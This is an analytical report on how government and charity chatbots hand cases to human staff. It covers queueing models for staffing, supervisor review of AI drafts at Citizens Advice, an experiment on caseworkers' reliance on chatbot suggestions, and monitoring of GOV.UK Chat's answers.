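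Frida runs all the time, but advisers are available only from 9 am to 3 pm on weekdays. That is 30 of the week's 168 hours, so for 82% of the week no adviser can take over a conversation. Someone who gets stuck at 8 pm on Friday can come back on Monday morning or send a written message. NAV answers written messages in 1.5 working days on average, so a reply might arrive on Tuesday. Both options require the user to take another step. A chatbot could instead take a contact number and a short description of the problem, put the case in the queue, and tell the user when to expect a call. This would pass the *SCOPE* test even when no adviser is available.

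### Whether Frida reduced calls

*Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* reports that Frida dealt with most inquiries itself and transferred about one in five to live chat. The study dates this figure only to "the past year", and it appeared in July 2022, almost two years after submission. The transfer rate doesn't measure how often Frida failed to help, because some of the people transferred had wanted an adviser all along and some of the others gave up without an answer.

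At peak demand, according to the same study, Frida handled as many inquiries as 220 advisers could. The peak came during the pandemic, when employers temporarily laid off large numbers of people after the government brought in restrictions on 12 March 2020. Many of those laid off needed information from NAV, and without Frida some would have faced a very long queue or no reply. But the comparison with 220 advisers converts conversations into staff time, and a conversation with Frida saves staff time only if the person would otherwise have contacted staff. Some might have used the search box instead.

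McVey tested this with a change that NAV made for other reasons. NAV put a Frida icon on every page of its website in late September 2020 and removed it on 28 June 2022, partly because demand had fallen and partly to fix accessibility faults. If the icon had been keeping people from contacting staff, those contacts should have risen after NAV removed it.

The method is an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. For each channel, McVey fitted this equation to monthly figures:

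inquiries = b₀ + b₁T + b₂D + b₃P + error

T counts the months from the start of the data, which cover 51 months from October 2020. D is 0 while the icon was visible and 1 afterwards, so b₂ measures any sudden jump. P counts the months since the icon disappeared, so b₃ measures any change in the slope. Norway had lifted its main pandemic measures in February 2022, only four months before the icon disappeared, so McVey ran the same analysis for that date as well.

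Frida's visibility did not appear to affect the number of people who contacted staff. McVey attributes this to many of them wanting to know about their own case, which Frida can't discuss. But use of Frida rose and fell with use of the website's search engine, which suggests that people used the two for similar purposes.

The result is good evidence that making the chatbot more prominent didn't noticeably relieve NAV's staff. It is weaker evidence about whether having a chatbot at all relieves them, because Frida stayed on the front page and the contact page, where people who want staff are likely to look. The comparison also had no control group, and NAV removed the icon when demand was already lower, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

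Contacts with staff fell anyway, from 5.2 million in 2019 to 4.0 million in 2024, and kept falling after the icon disappeared. McVey thinks the likely causes are better online applications, text message notifications and improvements at the contact centre, and that Frida and a better search engine may also have contributed.

Over the same period, the average conversation with staff got longer, perhaps because the questions that remained were harder. But NAV had also adopted new conversation techniques, and advisers who practise acknowledging a caller's situation may talk for longer. For planning, the total workload matters more than the cause. Contacts fell by 23%, so if the average one took 30% longer, staff would have as much work as before.

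### Town halls and potholes

About 100 Norwegian municipalities share a chatbot called Kommune-Kari. It gives everyone the same general information or a link and has no access to personal records. *User Interactions With a Municipality Chatbot* (2024) analysed 2,663 of its conversations from six municipalities. The researchers judged that 68% of its responses were relevant and that in 66% of conversations it offered help the person probably used.

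In the other third, people probably left without help from the chatbot. Some may have needed staff, and others may have asked something that a better chatbot could answer. The analysis doesn't show how many later telephoned the town hall. In the same analysis, short messages were more likely to get relevant responses, so someone who needs three sentences to explain a complicated situation is more likely to get an irrelevant reply. That person is also more likely to need a member of staff.

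*The Human Likeness of Government Chatbots* (Følstad, Larsen and Bjerkreim-Hanssen, 2023) also reports interviews with 16 residents. Most preferred self-service for general requests and did not fear losing contact with staff, but they wanted staff to be available when needed. A survey company recruited them and asked them to try the chatbot, so few were probably in serious trouble at the time.

In Atlanta, staff may deal with a case without ever talking to the person who reported it. The city's 311 service takes reports of non-emergency problems such as potholes and illegal dumping, and has accepted them through a chatbot since 2023. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews about the chatbot with 16 people, including one city official, and an analysis of 144 comments from a user survey.

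An official told Zhou and colleagues that the case system automatically closes cases reported through the chatbot at preset deadlines, even if nobody has dealt with the problem. The chatbot shows only whether a case is open or closed, so residents can't tell whether a pavement was repaired or the report expired. A referral can therefore fail at this stage after every earlier step has worked, while the records show a finished case. This is one official's account, and Zhou and colleagues don't estimate how often it happens. One user suggested that the service should tell residents when a case is overdue and promise that an agent will contact them, which would at least give staff a reason to look at the case.

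Some reports never became cases because people had trouble entering a location. When the chatbot asked "In which city?", people naturally answered "Atlanta", but the service covers only one of the metropolitan area's 140 municipalities. These problems stopped people from making a report in 10 of the interviews and came up in 8 of the survey comments.

Others went back to the telephone. One resident asked the chatbot how to get a business licence, received a link to general information, and rang 311 for the answer. Another had a case number that the chatbot could not find but a telephone agent could. Most interviewees were already active in their communities, so they were probably more willing than other residents to try again. One said a live agent in the chat would be a good backup for when the chatbot "starts going wonky".

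### Why queues grow so quickly

Each successful handover gives staff more work, and waits grow much faster than the work does. The simplest queue has one adviser, people who arrive at random, and conversations of varying length. Let s be the average length of a conversation and ρ the share of the adviser's time that conversations take up. In the long run,

average wait = s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

The bottom of the fraction, 1 − ρ, is the adviser's spare time, which she needs to catch up after several people arrive together. Going from 90% busy to 95% adds only a little work, but it halves the spare time and roughly doubles the wait. The table uses conversations that average ten minutes. The last column applies Erlang C, the standard formula for several advisers who share one queue.

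| Share of time busy | Wait with one adviser | Wait with ten advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 990 minutes | 96 minutes |

These are long-run averages and assume that nobody gives up waiting. A live chat that opens for six hours a day would close long before waits reached the length shown in the bottom row. The pattern still holds, and it explains why a service can run well for months and then suddenly develop long waits when a deadline brings in a few more people.

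The ten advisers keep waits shorter because any of them can take the next person. If managers split them into two specialist teams of five, each 90% busy, the average wait rises from 7 minutes to 15. Specialists may give better answers and may need less time, but sorting handovers into many small teams makes queues longer.

A manager can also overestimate how many staff a chatbot saves. Suppose ten advisers handle 54 conversations an hour, half of them lasting 5 minutes and half 15. They are busy for 540 of their 600 minutes. A chatbot then takes over all the 5-minute conversations. Staff now have half as many conversations, so the manager halves the team. But the remaining 27 conversations need 405 minutes and the five advisers have only 300, so the queue for staff grows for as long as the service is open.

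Staff can also use a chatbot to spot a queue early. NAV's advisers said that a sudden rush of questions to Frida on one topic shows them within minutes that something has gone wrong, such as an online system failing. Staff then write a new answer for Frida, alert the web editors and record a message for callers. People who only need to know that the system is down no longer have to wait for an adviser.

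### When people who hang up call back

The formulas above leave out people who give up waiting. Erlang-A, a common model for call centres, includes them but assumes that they never return. That assumption makes sense for a pizza shop, where a caller who hangs up can order elsewhere.

A queue model that assumes callers who give up won't ring back fits badly when they have nowhere else to go. SNAP, the US food assistance programme, requires an interview, which applicants in Missouri have to get by ringing a call centre. The lines were so congested that nearly half of all refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview, and a federal court ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to due process. One plaintiff had rung ten times in three days. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses call records disclosed in the case to build a queue model in which callers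 ring back.

In the researchers' model, some callers who hang up try again within hours and others days later, so long waits create more calls, which make the waits longer. A few never call back, and the researchers use this group to estimate how many people lose benefits because they could not get through. Callers who do reach staff may also have to ring again, because the interviewer asked for more documents or their benefits are due for renewal.

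At one of the four call centres Daw and colleagues studied, 52 staff spent about 22 minutes on each call. Over a nine-hour day they could complete about 1,280 calls, but around 2,930 came in. People who got through had waited nearly two hours. The researchers estimate that only about 620 of the daily calls came from people newly seeking benefits. The rest were repeat attempts, follow-ups and renewals.

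That centre would need 194 staff to bring its average wait below one minute under their model, and 125 under Erlang-A. The size of this gap is uncertain because the records didn't identify repeat callers, so the researchers had to assume plausible rates of calling back. At the two centres where Erlang-A came closest to the observed waits, the estimates were similar, with 217 staff against 203 at one and 58 under both models at the other. The gap was large only where Erlang-A could not reproduce the observed waits. A manager can compare a staffing formula's predicted waits with the observed ones before trusting it.

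In the model, shorter calls and extra staff can substitute for each other. Daw and colleagues estimate that the state could get waits below two minutes at the centre with 52 staff by cutting the time per call by 75% without hiring anyone, or by cutting it by 50% and hiring 50 more people. A 75% cut would leave five and a half minutes for an interview that decides whether a family gets help with food, so in practice the state would need more staff as well. The model's results also support less frequent renewals, which would prevent some calls.

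A chatbot could help such a centre by telling people before the interview which documents to have ready, if that saved them a second call. It would do harm if it sent more people to a line that can't answer them. Those people are likely to call again, often more desperate than the first time.

### Requests written with AI

People now use AI to write to government, which may be adding to the demand on staff. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked in 12 countries for services where demand had surged and where officials or another credible source blamed AI. They found 84, and officials made the connection in 58. Some German social courts, for example, largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI.

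Autonomous AI agents do not appear to be the cause so far. In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write the text and generally handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear examples of more advanced use, such as software navigating a government website on its own. They might have missed some, because officials can recognise AI-written prose more easily than a short form filled in by an agent.

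The evidence that AI caused the surges is only suggestive. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Most of the services receive written submissions such as court claims, complaints and requests for official documents, and only nine of the cases involved benefits and social protection. This evidence does not measure how many more people ask a chatbot for an adviser.

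The changes they found still matter for staffing. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50. In the queue formula, longer requests raise both s and ρ, so staff can fall behind even if the number of people asking for help stays the same. A claimant who brings four pages of AI-written legal argument to a live chat will take longer to help than one who asks why her money is late, even if both have the same problem.

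Governments had responded in just over half of the cases. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools of their own, for example to sort public comments or detect forged medical certificates. In 14 they made it harder to submit a request, for example with fees, limits on access or blocked internet addresses. Those measures work quickly, but they deter poor people and those with weak digital skills most. NAV had introduced Frida partly to give its advisers more time on the telephone for people who struggle with digital services.

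## Staff who check AI drafts before the public hears them

An adviser who takes over a difficult conversation may still get her answer from an AI system. At some offices of the charity network Citizens Advice, advisers can put questions to Caddy, an AI system that drafts replies. A supervisor must approve each draft before the adviser passes it on to the client. This prior approval protects the client only if the supervisor notices the draft's mistakes.

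### How a question passes through Caddy

Before Caddy, a trainee adviser with a hard case messaged a supervisor, who identified the legal issue and suggested what to do. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* explains that demand then outgrew the supply of experienced supervisors, so trainees and their clients had to wait for replies.

Citizens Advice staff in Greater Manchester had a prototype of Caddy running after about four weeks. The version that other offices could use took about a year because people worked on it as volunteers for roughly two days a week. These details come from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations' *Building Caddy*, a Q&A with Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice at one of the council's events.

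Suppose a man rings about his late mother's Winter Fuel Payment. The adviser types his question into the chat software her office already uses. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance for advisers, AdviserNet. A language model (Anthropic's Claude, in March 2025) then writes a draft answer with links to the pages it used.

The draft goes to a supervisor, who can add corrections or context in a box and then presses thumbs up or thumbs down. If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser receives it with any additions. If the supervisor rejects it, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. She then explains the answer to the caller in her own words.

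A bad draft therefore can't influence the adviser unless the supervisor approves it. But the supervisor hasn't spoken to the client. If the adviser types only "does my client have to pay back the Winter Fuel Payment?", the supervisor may approve a correct statement of the £35,000 rule without learning that the client is an executor. The adviser knows this and is the last person who could notice that the answer doesn't fit, but she may miss the problem because she is unsure of the rules, which is why she asked.

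Stanford Law School reports that vague or incomplete questions led to weaker answers in the pilot, and that the team planned to train advisers to write better questions and to have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

### What the Caddy trial measured

The main figures come from an early randomised controlled trial by the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the government team that developed Caddy with the charity. The team's own summary, *Caddy*, describes the results as "initial". It reports that 80% of Caddy's drafts were good enough to pass on without revision. Replies took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as those without it to report confidence in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue.

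UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from over 1,000 calls. It also words the last finding differently, reporting that advisers were 1.5 times as likely to *say* they could resolve the issue. That is a weaker result, because an adviser who confidently gives a wrong answer will also say she resolved it. The accounts don't give the rates behind "twice as likely", and a rise from 40% to 80% of advisers would matter much more than one from 5% to 10%.

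The 80% is the share of answers that supervisors accepted, though Stanford Law School treats it as the share that were correct. The two can differ a lot. In an invented example, one office's Caddy writes 80 right drafts and 20 wrong ones, and the supervisors approve only the 80 right ones. At another office, it writes 70 right drafts and 30 wrong ones, and the supervisors approve all the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Both offices report 80% approval, but at the second, one in eight approved answers is wrong.

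To tell the offices apart, someone would have to judge the drafts independently of the supervisors. i.AI has used expert reviewers in this way to evaluate other tools. When it evaluated Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations by theme, for the Scottish Government, expert reviewers also checked each response by hand for comparison. For Medguard, a research project on prescribing, experts reviewed 277 cases. The system had found every known prescribing problem, but it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. i.AI's *Building better frontline services* attributes the failures mainly to poor reasoning about the patient's context, since the system's medical knowledge was adequate. A supervisor who checks whether Caddy has stated a rule correctly could miss the same kind of fault.

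No full report of the Caddy trial appears to be public. In July 2026, i.AI's list of publications, *Insights*, included several evaluations of Consult and one of Extract, a tool for planning records, but only a March 2025 blog post on Caddy. Without a full report, readers cannot check how many advisers took part, how i.AI assigned them to groups, or whether any approved answers later proved wrong.

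Accounts of the time saved also differ. Stanford Law School says response times fell by 50%, from 10 minutes to 4, but that is a fall of 60%. Sky News reported that the average length of the whole phone call fell from eight minutes to four. The two figures can't describe the same calls, because a call in which the adviser waits four minutes for Caddy's reply must last longer than four minutes. Perhaps the average for calls includes many in which nobody needed Caddy. Caddy is faster than the old process in every account, but a manager working out how many more clients an office could help would get different answers from the two measures.

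### The supervisor bottleneck

Caddy reduces the work a supervisor does on each question, but a supervisor still has to read every draft. Advisers may also ask more often if asking becomes quicker. Some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases, and the team began exploring this for experienced staff.

Self-approval would remove the design's most useful feature, which is that someone checks the draft before the adviser sees it. Someone would also have to decide which cases are low-risk. The heating payment question looks low-risk until the adviser mentions the death, and an adviser who doesn't realise the death matters will classify the case as routine.

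Citizens Advice has also planned a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review. The label is hard to justify statistically. Even if supervisors never miss a mistake, an answer they approve 50 times in a row without changes could still be wrong for up to about 6% of the clients who get it, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 approvals in a row.

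An answer in the bank, like one of Frida's prepared answers, could be perfectly worded and still go to the wrong person. Answers also go out of date when the rules change, so each would need an expiry date and a staff member responsible for renewing it.

The bank could still make supervisors better at checking. Suppose they receive 100 drafts, of which 20 need correction, and the bank handles 50 of the other 80. Supervisors then read only 50 drafts, and the share that need correction rises from 20% to 40%. People probably read more carefully when they expect to find mistakes. But the workload falls by less than half, because the remaining drafts take longer on average.

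When a charity asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step, Pearson called the role a "crucial safeguard" but confirmed that Citizens Advice planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. SCVO also records his view that Caddy fits the accreditation scheme for immigration advisers because a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates each response. That reasoning would not cover answers sent without a supervisor's check.

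The plans include a version that speaks directly to the public. Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025) includes Sparky, an energy advice chatbot from the same Greater Manchester group. The group had discussed with the national charity how Sparky could become part of a "client facing Caddy". The nomination says that Sparky passes complex queries from vulnerable users to a trained adviser, but gives no figures on how often it does so or how many such queries it misses. Staff would see only the cases that such a chatbot referred, so the main safeguard would be referral instead of staff approval before each answer is sent.

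The rollout has been slower than planned. Caddy started at two centres in Greater Manchester, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*, and Citizens Advice intended to take it nationwide in 2025. By early September 2026, *Building better frontline services* reported that over 40 offices were using it and more than 70 were on a waiting list, and that the eventual aim was to reach all 250.

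The same page says that Caddy sends responses for human checks "when needed", but i.AI's earlier summary said that staff always reviewed them. The new wording may just be loose, or some offices may already let advisers use answers without a supervisor checking them. The page also gives a 90% "approval rating from advisers", which sounds like a measure of satisfaction. It doesn't show that the share of drafts supervisors approve has risen from 80%.

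### An experiment with wrong suggestions

Whether prior approval protects clients depends on how well staff recognise bad drafts. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had four years' experience on average. They help people apply for many benefits, including SNAP food assistance, but don't decide applications.

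The researchers based their questions on errors that state agencies had made in real SNAP cases, such as overlooked income or wrongly applied deductions. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and specialists who had audited SNAP cases revised them, with at least two confirming each answer. The experiment used 89 of the resulting 770 multiple-choice questions. Each came with a short profile of an imaginary client, including age and disability status.

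Every caseworker answered 45 questions between May and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 31 people to work without suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had collected these right and wrong answers from two OpenAI models in advance, so they could control exactly how accurate the suggestions were. They used ten levels of accuracy, from 53% to 100%.

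Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. With suggestions, their accuracy depended on the quality of the chatbot:

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots helped on average. The good ones helped a great deal, but people who saw an almost perfect chatbot still got nearly a quarter of the questions wrong.

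Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of a single wrong suggestion by looking at the 35 questions where some caseworkers had been shown one. These questions were harder than the rest, and people without suggestions got only 38% of them right. Accuracy rose to 73% with a correct suggestion and fell to about 18% with a wrong one.

Wrong chatbot answers reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on the easiest questions. Caseworkers got 75% of these right without help, but about 30% when the chatbot was wrong. Many must therefore have given up an answer they would have reached on their own.

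The same figures show how good a chatbot has to be before staff are better off with it than without it. If a is the share of suggestions that are right, staff accuracy with the chatbot is:

a × (accuracy with a right suggestion) + (1 − a) × (accuracy with a wrong suggestion)

Setting this equal to staff accuracy without suggestions gives the break-even point in the last column.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
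|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Even a chatbot that is usually wrong would help these caseworkers on hard questions, but on easy questions a chatbot has to be right more than 80% of the time to avoid making their answers worse. This calculation assumes that a suggestion has the same effect whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, which fits the finding that people didn't follow accurate chatbots noticeably more often than inaccurate ones.

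The figures for easy questions should be treated with caution because they are based on only four questions. The researchers also classified questions as easy if the group without suggestions did well on them, so some may have counted as easy because of a few lucky answers. That would exaggerate the fall from 75%. It doesn't explain the gap between 85% with right suggestions and 30% with wrong ones, because that comparison leaves out the group used to classify the questions.

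Wrong suggestions did the caseworkers in this experiment the most harm in simple cases, and an adviser who approves her own drafts in such cases is in much the same position. A chatbot probably makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, which limits the damage. Experience may not protect her much, since caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly related to their accuracy.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

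The same caseworkers followed wrong suggestions (over-reliance) and rejected right ones (under-reliance), because they couldn't tell which were which. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of 0.04 with its real accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so a manager would have learned almost nothing about the chatbot's quality by asking them.

Caseworkers reported following the chatbot's suggestions about 70% of the time. How often they agreed with it didn't depend significantly on its quality or change significantly as they worked through the questions. Instead, some caseworkers tended to trust it and others didn't. Those who thought it was accurate scored higher, but only because even the worst version was slightly better than the average caseworker working alone. The same trust would have lowered their scores if the chatbot had been worse than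 its users.

Caseworkers can also rely too little on an accurate chatbot, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' accuracy rose roughly in step with the chatbot's until the chatbot reached about 80%. Beyond that they fell behind, and above 90% the gap was wide. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for those without one, but they would have scored 100% by agreeing with it every time. A department that pays for a better model may therefore see little improvement in its staff's answers.

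The researchers consider it a much larger problem when caseworkers don't use correct suggestions than when they follow wrong ones. Their figures support this for a reasonably good chatbot. If it is right 85% of the time on the 35 questions, caseworkers would get about 23 of every 100 answers wrong despite a correct suggestion and about 12 wrong after a wrong one. They would have missed most of those 12 anyway, so the wrong suggestions would add about three errors. Overall, the chatbot would raise the number of correct answers per 100 from 38 to about 65.

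However, counting both kinds of error equally ignores their different effects on the client. A caseworker who ignores a correct suggestion leaves the client no worse off than before the office had a chatbot. But a caseworker who gives up a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one makes the service worse for that client, and the mistake may be more convincing when it comes from a tool people trust. A public service could reasonably accept that staff will ignore some correct suggestions if this helps avoid such mistakes, especially ones that would stop someone from claiming.

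Caseworkers also did worse, with or without suggestions, on questions where the answer depended on the client's circumstances. In one, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed for a client over 60 but not for a younger adult without a disability. The answer to the heating payment question also depended on the person's circumstances, but here the caseworkers had the relevant fact on the screen.

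### How far the results apply to supervisors

A supervisor at Citizens Advice can open the page that Caddy cites, whereas the researchers asked participants in this experiment not to use Google, policy manuals or other chatbots. She can also reject a draft because it looks doubtful, even if she doesn't know the right answer. In the experiment, a caseworker who distrusted a wrong suggestion but chose a different wrong answer got the same score as one who believed it. The 18% therefore doesn't measure how many bad drafts a supervisor would stop.

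The caseworkers were also generalists who cover a dozen or more programmes. Only 4% were very familiar with the material, and they said that about half the questions resembled their daily work. Specialists in a benefits agency would probably make fewer mistakes, so the 51% error rate of caseworkers without suggestions is a poor estimate of q, the staff error rate in the referral rule.

The wrong suggestions were unusually hard to spot because SNAP experts had helped choose the most plausible one available for each question. Some of a real chatbot's errors would be more obvious.

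Other features of the experiment probably made the chatbot look more useful than it would be at work. Nobody had to think of a good question to ask it, and the experts had picked its most helpful correct answers. The multiple-choice format also made the questions easier for the chatbot. The real tool behind the experiment, built by the American company Nava, got 85% of them right, but only 76% when the researchers removed the answer options.

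37% of the caseworkers failed a check of whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results because divided attention is normal in this job, and the results were similar without them. A supervisor with a queue of drafts is also unlikely to read every one with full attention.

### Drafts and suggestions in daily work

Nava piloted its chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot fetched answers from approved sources and cited them. When a question was outside its scope, it either replied that it had no answer or gave a link. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, and they submitted an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that use declined over time. Use was higher at sites that process many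 new clients quickly than at those that work with people for months. Heavier use was also associated with active training and support from colleagues.

These figures show that about a third of caseworkers ignored the chatbot altogether in their everyday work. The experiment couldn't measure this kind of under-reliance because its participants saw a suggestion for every question.

The pilot's headline result is an estimated 40% relative improvement in accuracy, which would raise caseworkers from the 49% in the experiment to about 69%. Chen and colleagues studied accuracy in the randomised experiment, so the estimate isn't evidence that clients in the pilot got better answers. The pilot's results on whether the chatbot made the work less demanding were inconclusive because the sample was small and few people completed the final survey.

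Time savings may also depend on what the AI replaces. In the experiment, caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so reading the chatbot's text took about as long as thinking alone. Caseworkers with suggestions also read more text in the same time, which left them less time to question it. Caddy could save minutes because it replaced a search and a wait for a supervisor's written reply.

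The Money Advice Trust, the charity behind National Debtline, has used AI to draft the letters that confirm a client's debt advice. The trust's director of strategy reports in *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* (Joseph) that the letters can be more personal than staff could otherwise produce in large numbers. Testing the effect on clients is listed as future work.

Checking such a letter differs from checking a Caddy draft because the adviser has already given the advice. The reviewer can compare the letter with a record of what the adviser said instead of working out the answer again, which should make it easier to notice an invented payment date or a missing warning. But if the advice was wrong, a letter that matches it will still pass the check and repeat the mistake to the client in writing.

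### Making the check work better

The simplest remedy is to show where an answer came from, as both Caddy and Nava's chatbot do. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the policy word for word so that staff can verify it. They cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and others in which citations increased people's trust in AI answers. That added trust is harmful when an answer is wrong and the reader doesn't open the source to check it. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations also make caseworkers more accurate.

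Citations don't show whether a rule applies to the client. A supervisor who follows the link in a draft about the £35,000 threshold will find the rule exactly as Caddy stated it. A more useful display might list the rule's conditions next to what the adviser has said about the client, so that the supervisor can see which facts are missing.

Confidence scores could direct a supervisor's attention to doubtful drafts, but earlier research cited by Gosciak and colleagues found that they do little for accuracy when people and the model get the same questions wrong. That often happened in their own study, where 20 of the 35 questions with wrong suggestions were hard ones that caseworkers rarely got right without help. A low score on one of those questions gives the caseworker a reason to doubt the chatbot but no better answer. In an office, the score would be more useful for deciding which drafts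 to send to a specialist, provided it matched the error rate on the office's own questions.

Showing staff an alternative answer hasn't clearly helped either. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, there was no clear gain on the questions the model got wrong. The suggestions didn't make people's answers to those questions much worse, whereas single wrong suggestions did in Los Angeles, but the questions and participants were too different for a direct comparison.

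There is little evidence that general warnings about AI mistakes work. Gosciak and colleagues cite research on misinformation and a 2021 experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača, who tested a warning that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had required for algorithmic risk assessments. Warnings can also make people distrust correct advice, which is hard to avoid when every draft carries the same notice and readers can't tell from it which drafts are wrong. If a chatbot is right 85% of the time, a notice that made staff ignore more suggestions at random would lose more right answers than it gained.

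Staff could also write down their own answer before seeing the draft. The Los Angeles experiment didn't test this, but its results suggest it might work better on easy questions than on hard ones. Three-quarters of the caseworkers knew the answer to easy questions, so most would notice that a wrong suggestion contradicted what they had just written. They might still change their minds, but they would have a reason to look up the rule. On hard questions, most people's first answer would be wrong, and committing to it could make them more reluctant to accept a correct suggestion.

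Answering first also takes time. A supervisor who has to research each question before opening the draft is following the process that Caddy replaced. An office could require this step only for a sample of drafts, or where a mistake would be costly, such as telling someone that they have no right to a benefit. For such consequential questions, Gosciak and colleagues raise the stricter option of not using a chatbot at all. That would prevent over-reliance, but staff would lose the help on hard questions, where the chatbot raised their accuracy by 45 percentage points when it was right.

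Before choosing among these remedies, an office needs to know how many bad drafts its supervisors let through. It could mix drafts with known errors into the normal queue and use software to keep them from reaching an adviser, even if a supervisor approves them. If supervisors caught 150 of 200 planted errors, the office could be fairly confident that they catch between 69% and 81% of errors of that kind. It could also estimate how often supervisors reject good answers from their decisions on drafts already known to be correct.

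The planted drafts should include some that state the law correctly for a client whose case needs a specialist. The published Caddy results don't show how often supervisors recognise such a case, and the Los Angeles experiment didn't measure it because every question had a right answer among the options. If a supervisor approves the £35,000 rule for the executor's adviser, the executor isn't referred to a specialist, even though two members of staff have dealt with the case.

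## Monitoring answers that no member of staff reads first

A supervisor at Citizens Advice can stop a bad Caddy draft before the client hears it. GOV.UK Chat's answers go straight to the public, so officials can only check them afterwards. In the seven weeks before its official launch, the chatbot handled over 15,000 questions, or about 300 a day. At five minutes per answer, four officials could read them all. At 30,000 questions a day, reading every answer would take more than 350 officials, so most would go unread.

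### Who can act, and how quickly

Officials have several ways to control answers they don't read first. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who acts | How fast it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the scope | Officials and developers | A day or two to introduce, then at once in every new conversation |
| Automated flags | Software, then the team that runs the chatbot | Seconds to raise a flag, hours or days for someone to read it |
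| Sampled review | Subject experts | Days or weeks |
| Complaints | Users and outside experts | Hours to months, once someone notices a mistake |
| Correcting a source page | The department that owns the page | Days to agree the wording, then probably minutes |
| Switching off | A few authorised administrators | Minutes |

Within two days of its launch, America.gov's chatbot had stopped answering certain political questions, although it still debunked some of President Trump's claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. Users see the same refusal whether officials limit a topic for safety or political reasons, so a service should record who ordered each limit and why.

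GOV.UK Chat also has automated live monitoring, which tracks real conversations and flags possible safety and quality problems for staff to review. The Government Digital Service says this happens "in a timely manner" but gives no target time. It keeps the code for identifying "unintended responses" in a private repository, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, which makes the checks harder to evade but also prevents outsiders from judging them. Monitoring relies on detectable problems, such as abusive language or a claim that the cited page doesn't support. The reply that told LITRG's pensioner on £33,000 that she could keep her heating payment might not have been flagged, because it was polite and linked to the right page.

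Subject experts can find subtler mistakes, but only in the answers they read. In earlier work on the chatbot, HMRC specialists helped score its accuracy, and the team compared its answers with examples written by content designers, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. Reviewers in the first public pilot scored a number of question-answer pairs equal to 4.5% of the questions asked. In the second, smaller pilot, the Government Digital Service reviewed the answers to half the questions, a share that would be hard to maintain as use grows.

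Reviewers also need to know the subject well. A reviewer could add the missing £100,000 limit to the childcare answer that Dan Neidle criticised and still leave the answer incomplete. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* points out that eligibility depends on expected adjusted net income, not on salary alone. A parent who pays into a pension could therefore have a salary above the limit but an adjusted net income below it.

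According to Which?, users can report a problem through a feedback option behind three dots beside the text box. But people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain. Neidle could spot the childcare error because he knew the rule. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that, two months before the launch, a minister told the House of Lords that the government assessed the chatbot through "structured user testing and independent evaluation". LBC reports that another minister, Ian Murray, claimed it had been "tested to essentially destruction", but Neidle still found mistakes with a handful of questions.

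Even when staff confirm a mistake, they may be unable to warn the person who received the answer. The service keeps its logs for 12 months but stores them separately from people's login identities, which protects privacy. It might instead be able to add a correction to the person's chat history, which the app saves for 90 days.

Staff can sometimes fix the cause of an error by editing the guidance. According to DSIT, GOV.UK's publishing software sends a new copy of a page to the chatbot's search index each time someone publishes or updates the page. A clearer page can therefore soon improve the chatbot's answers, and it also helps people who read the website.

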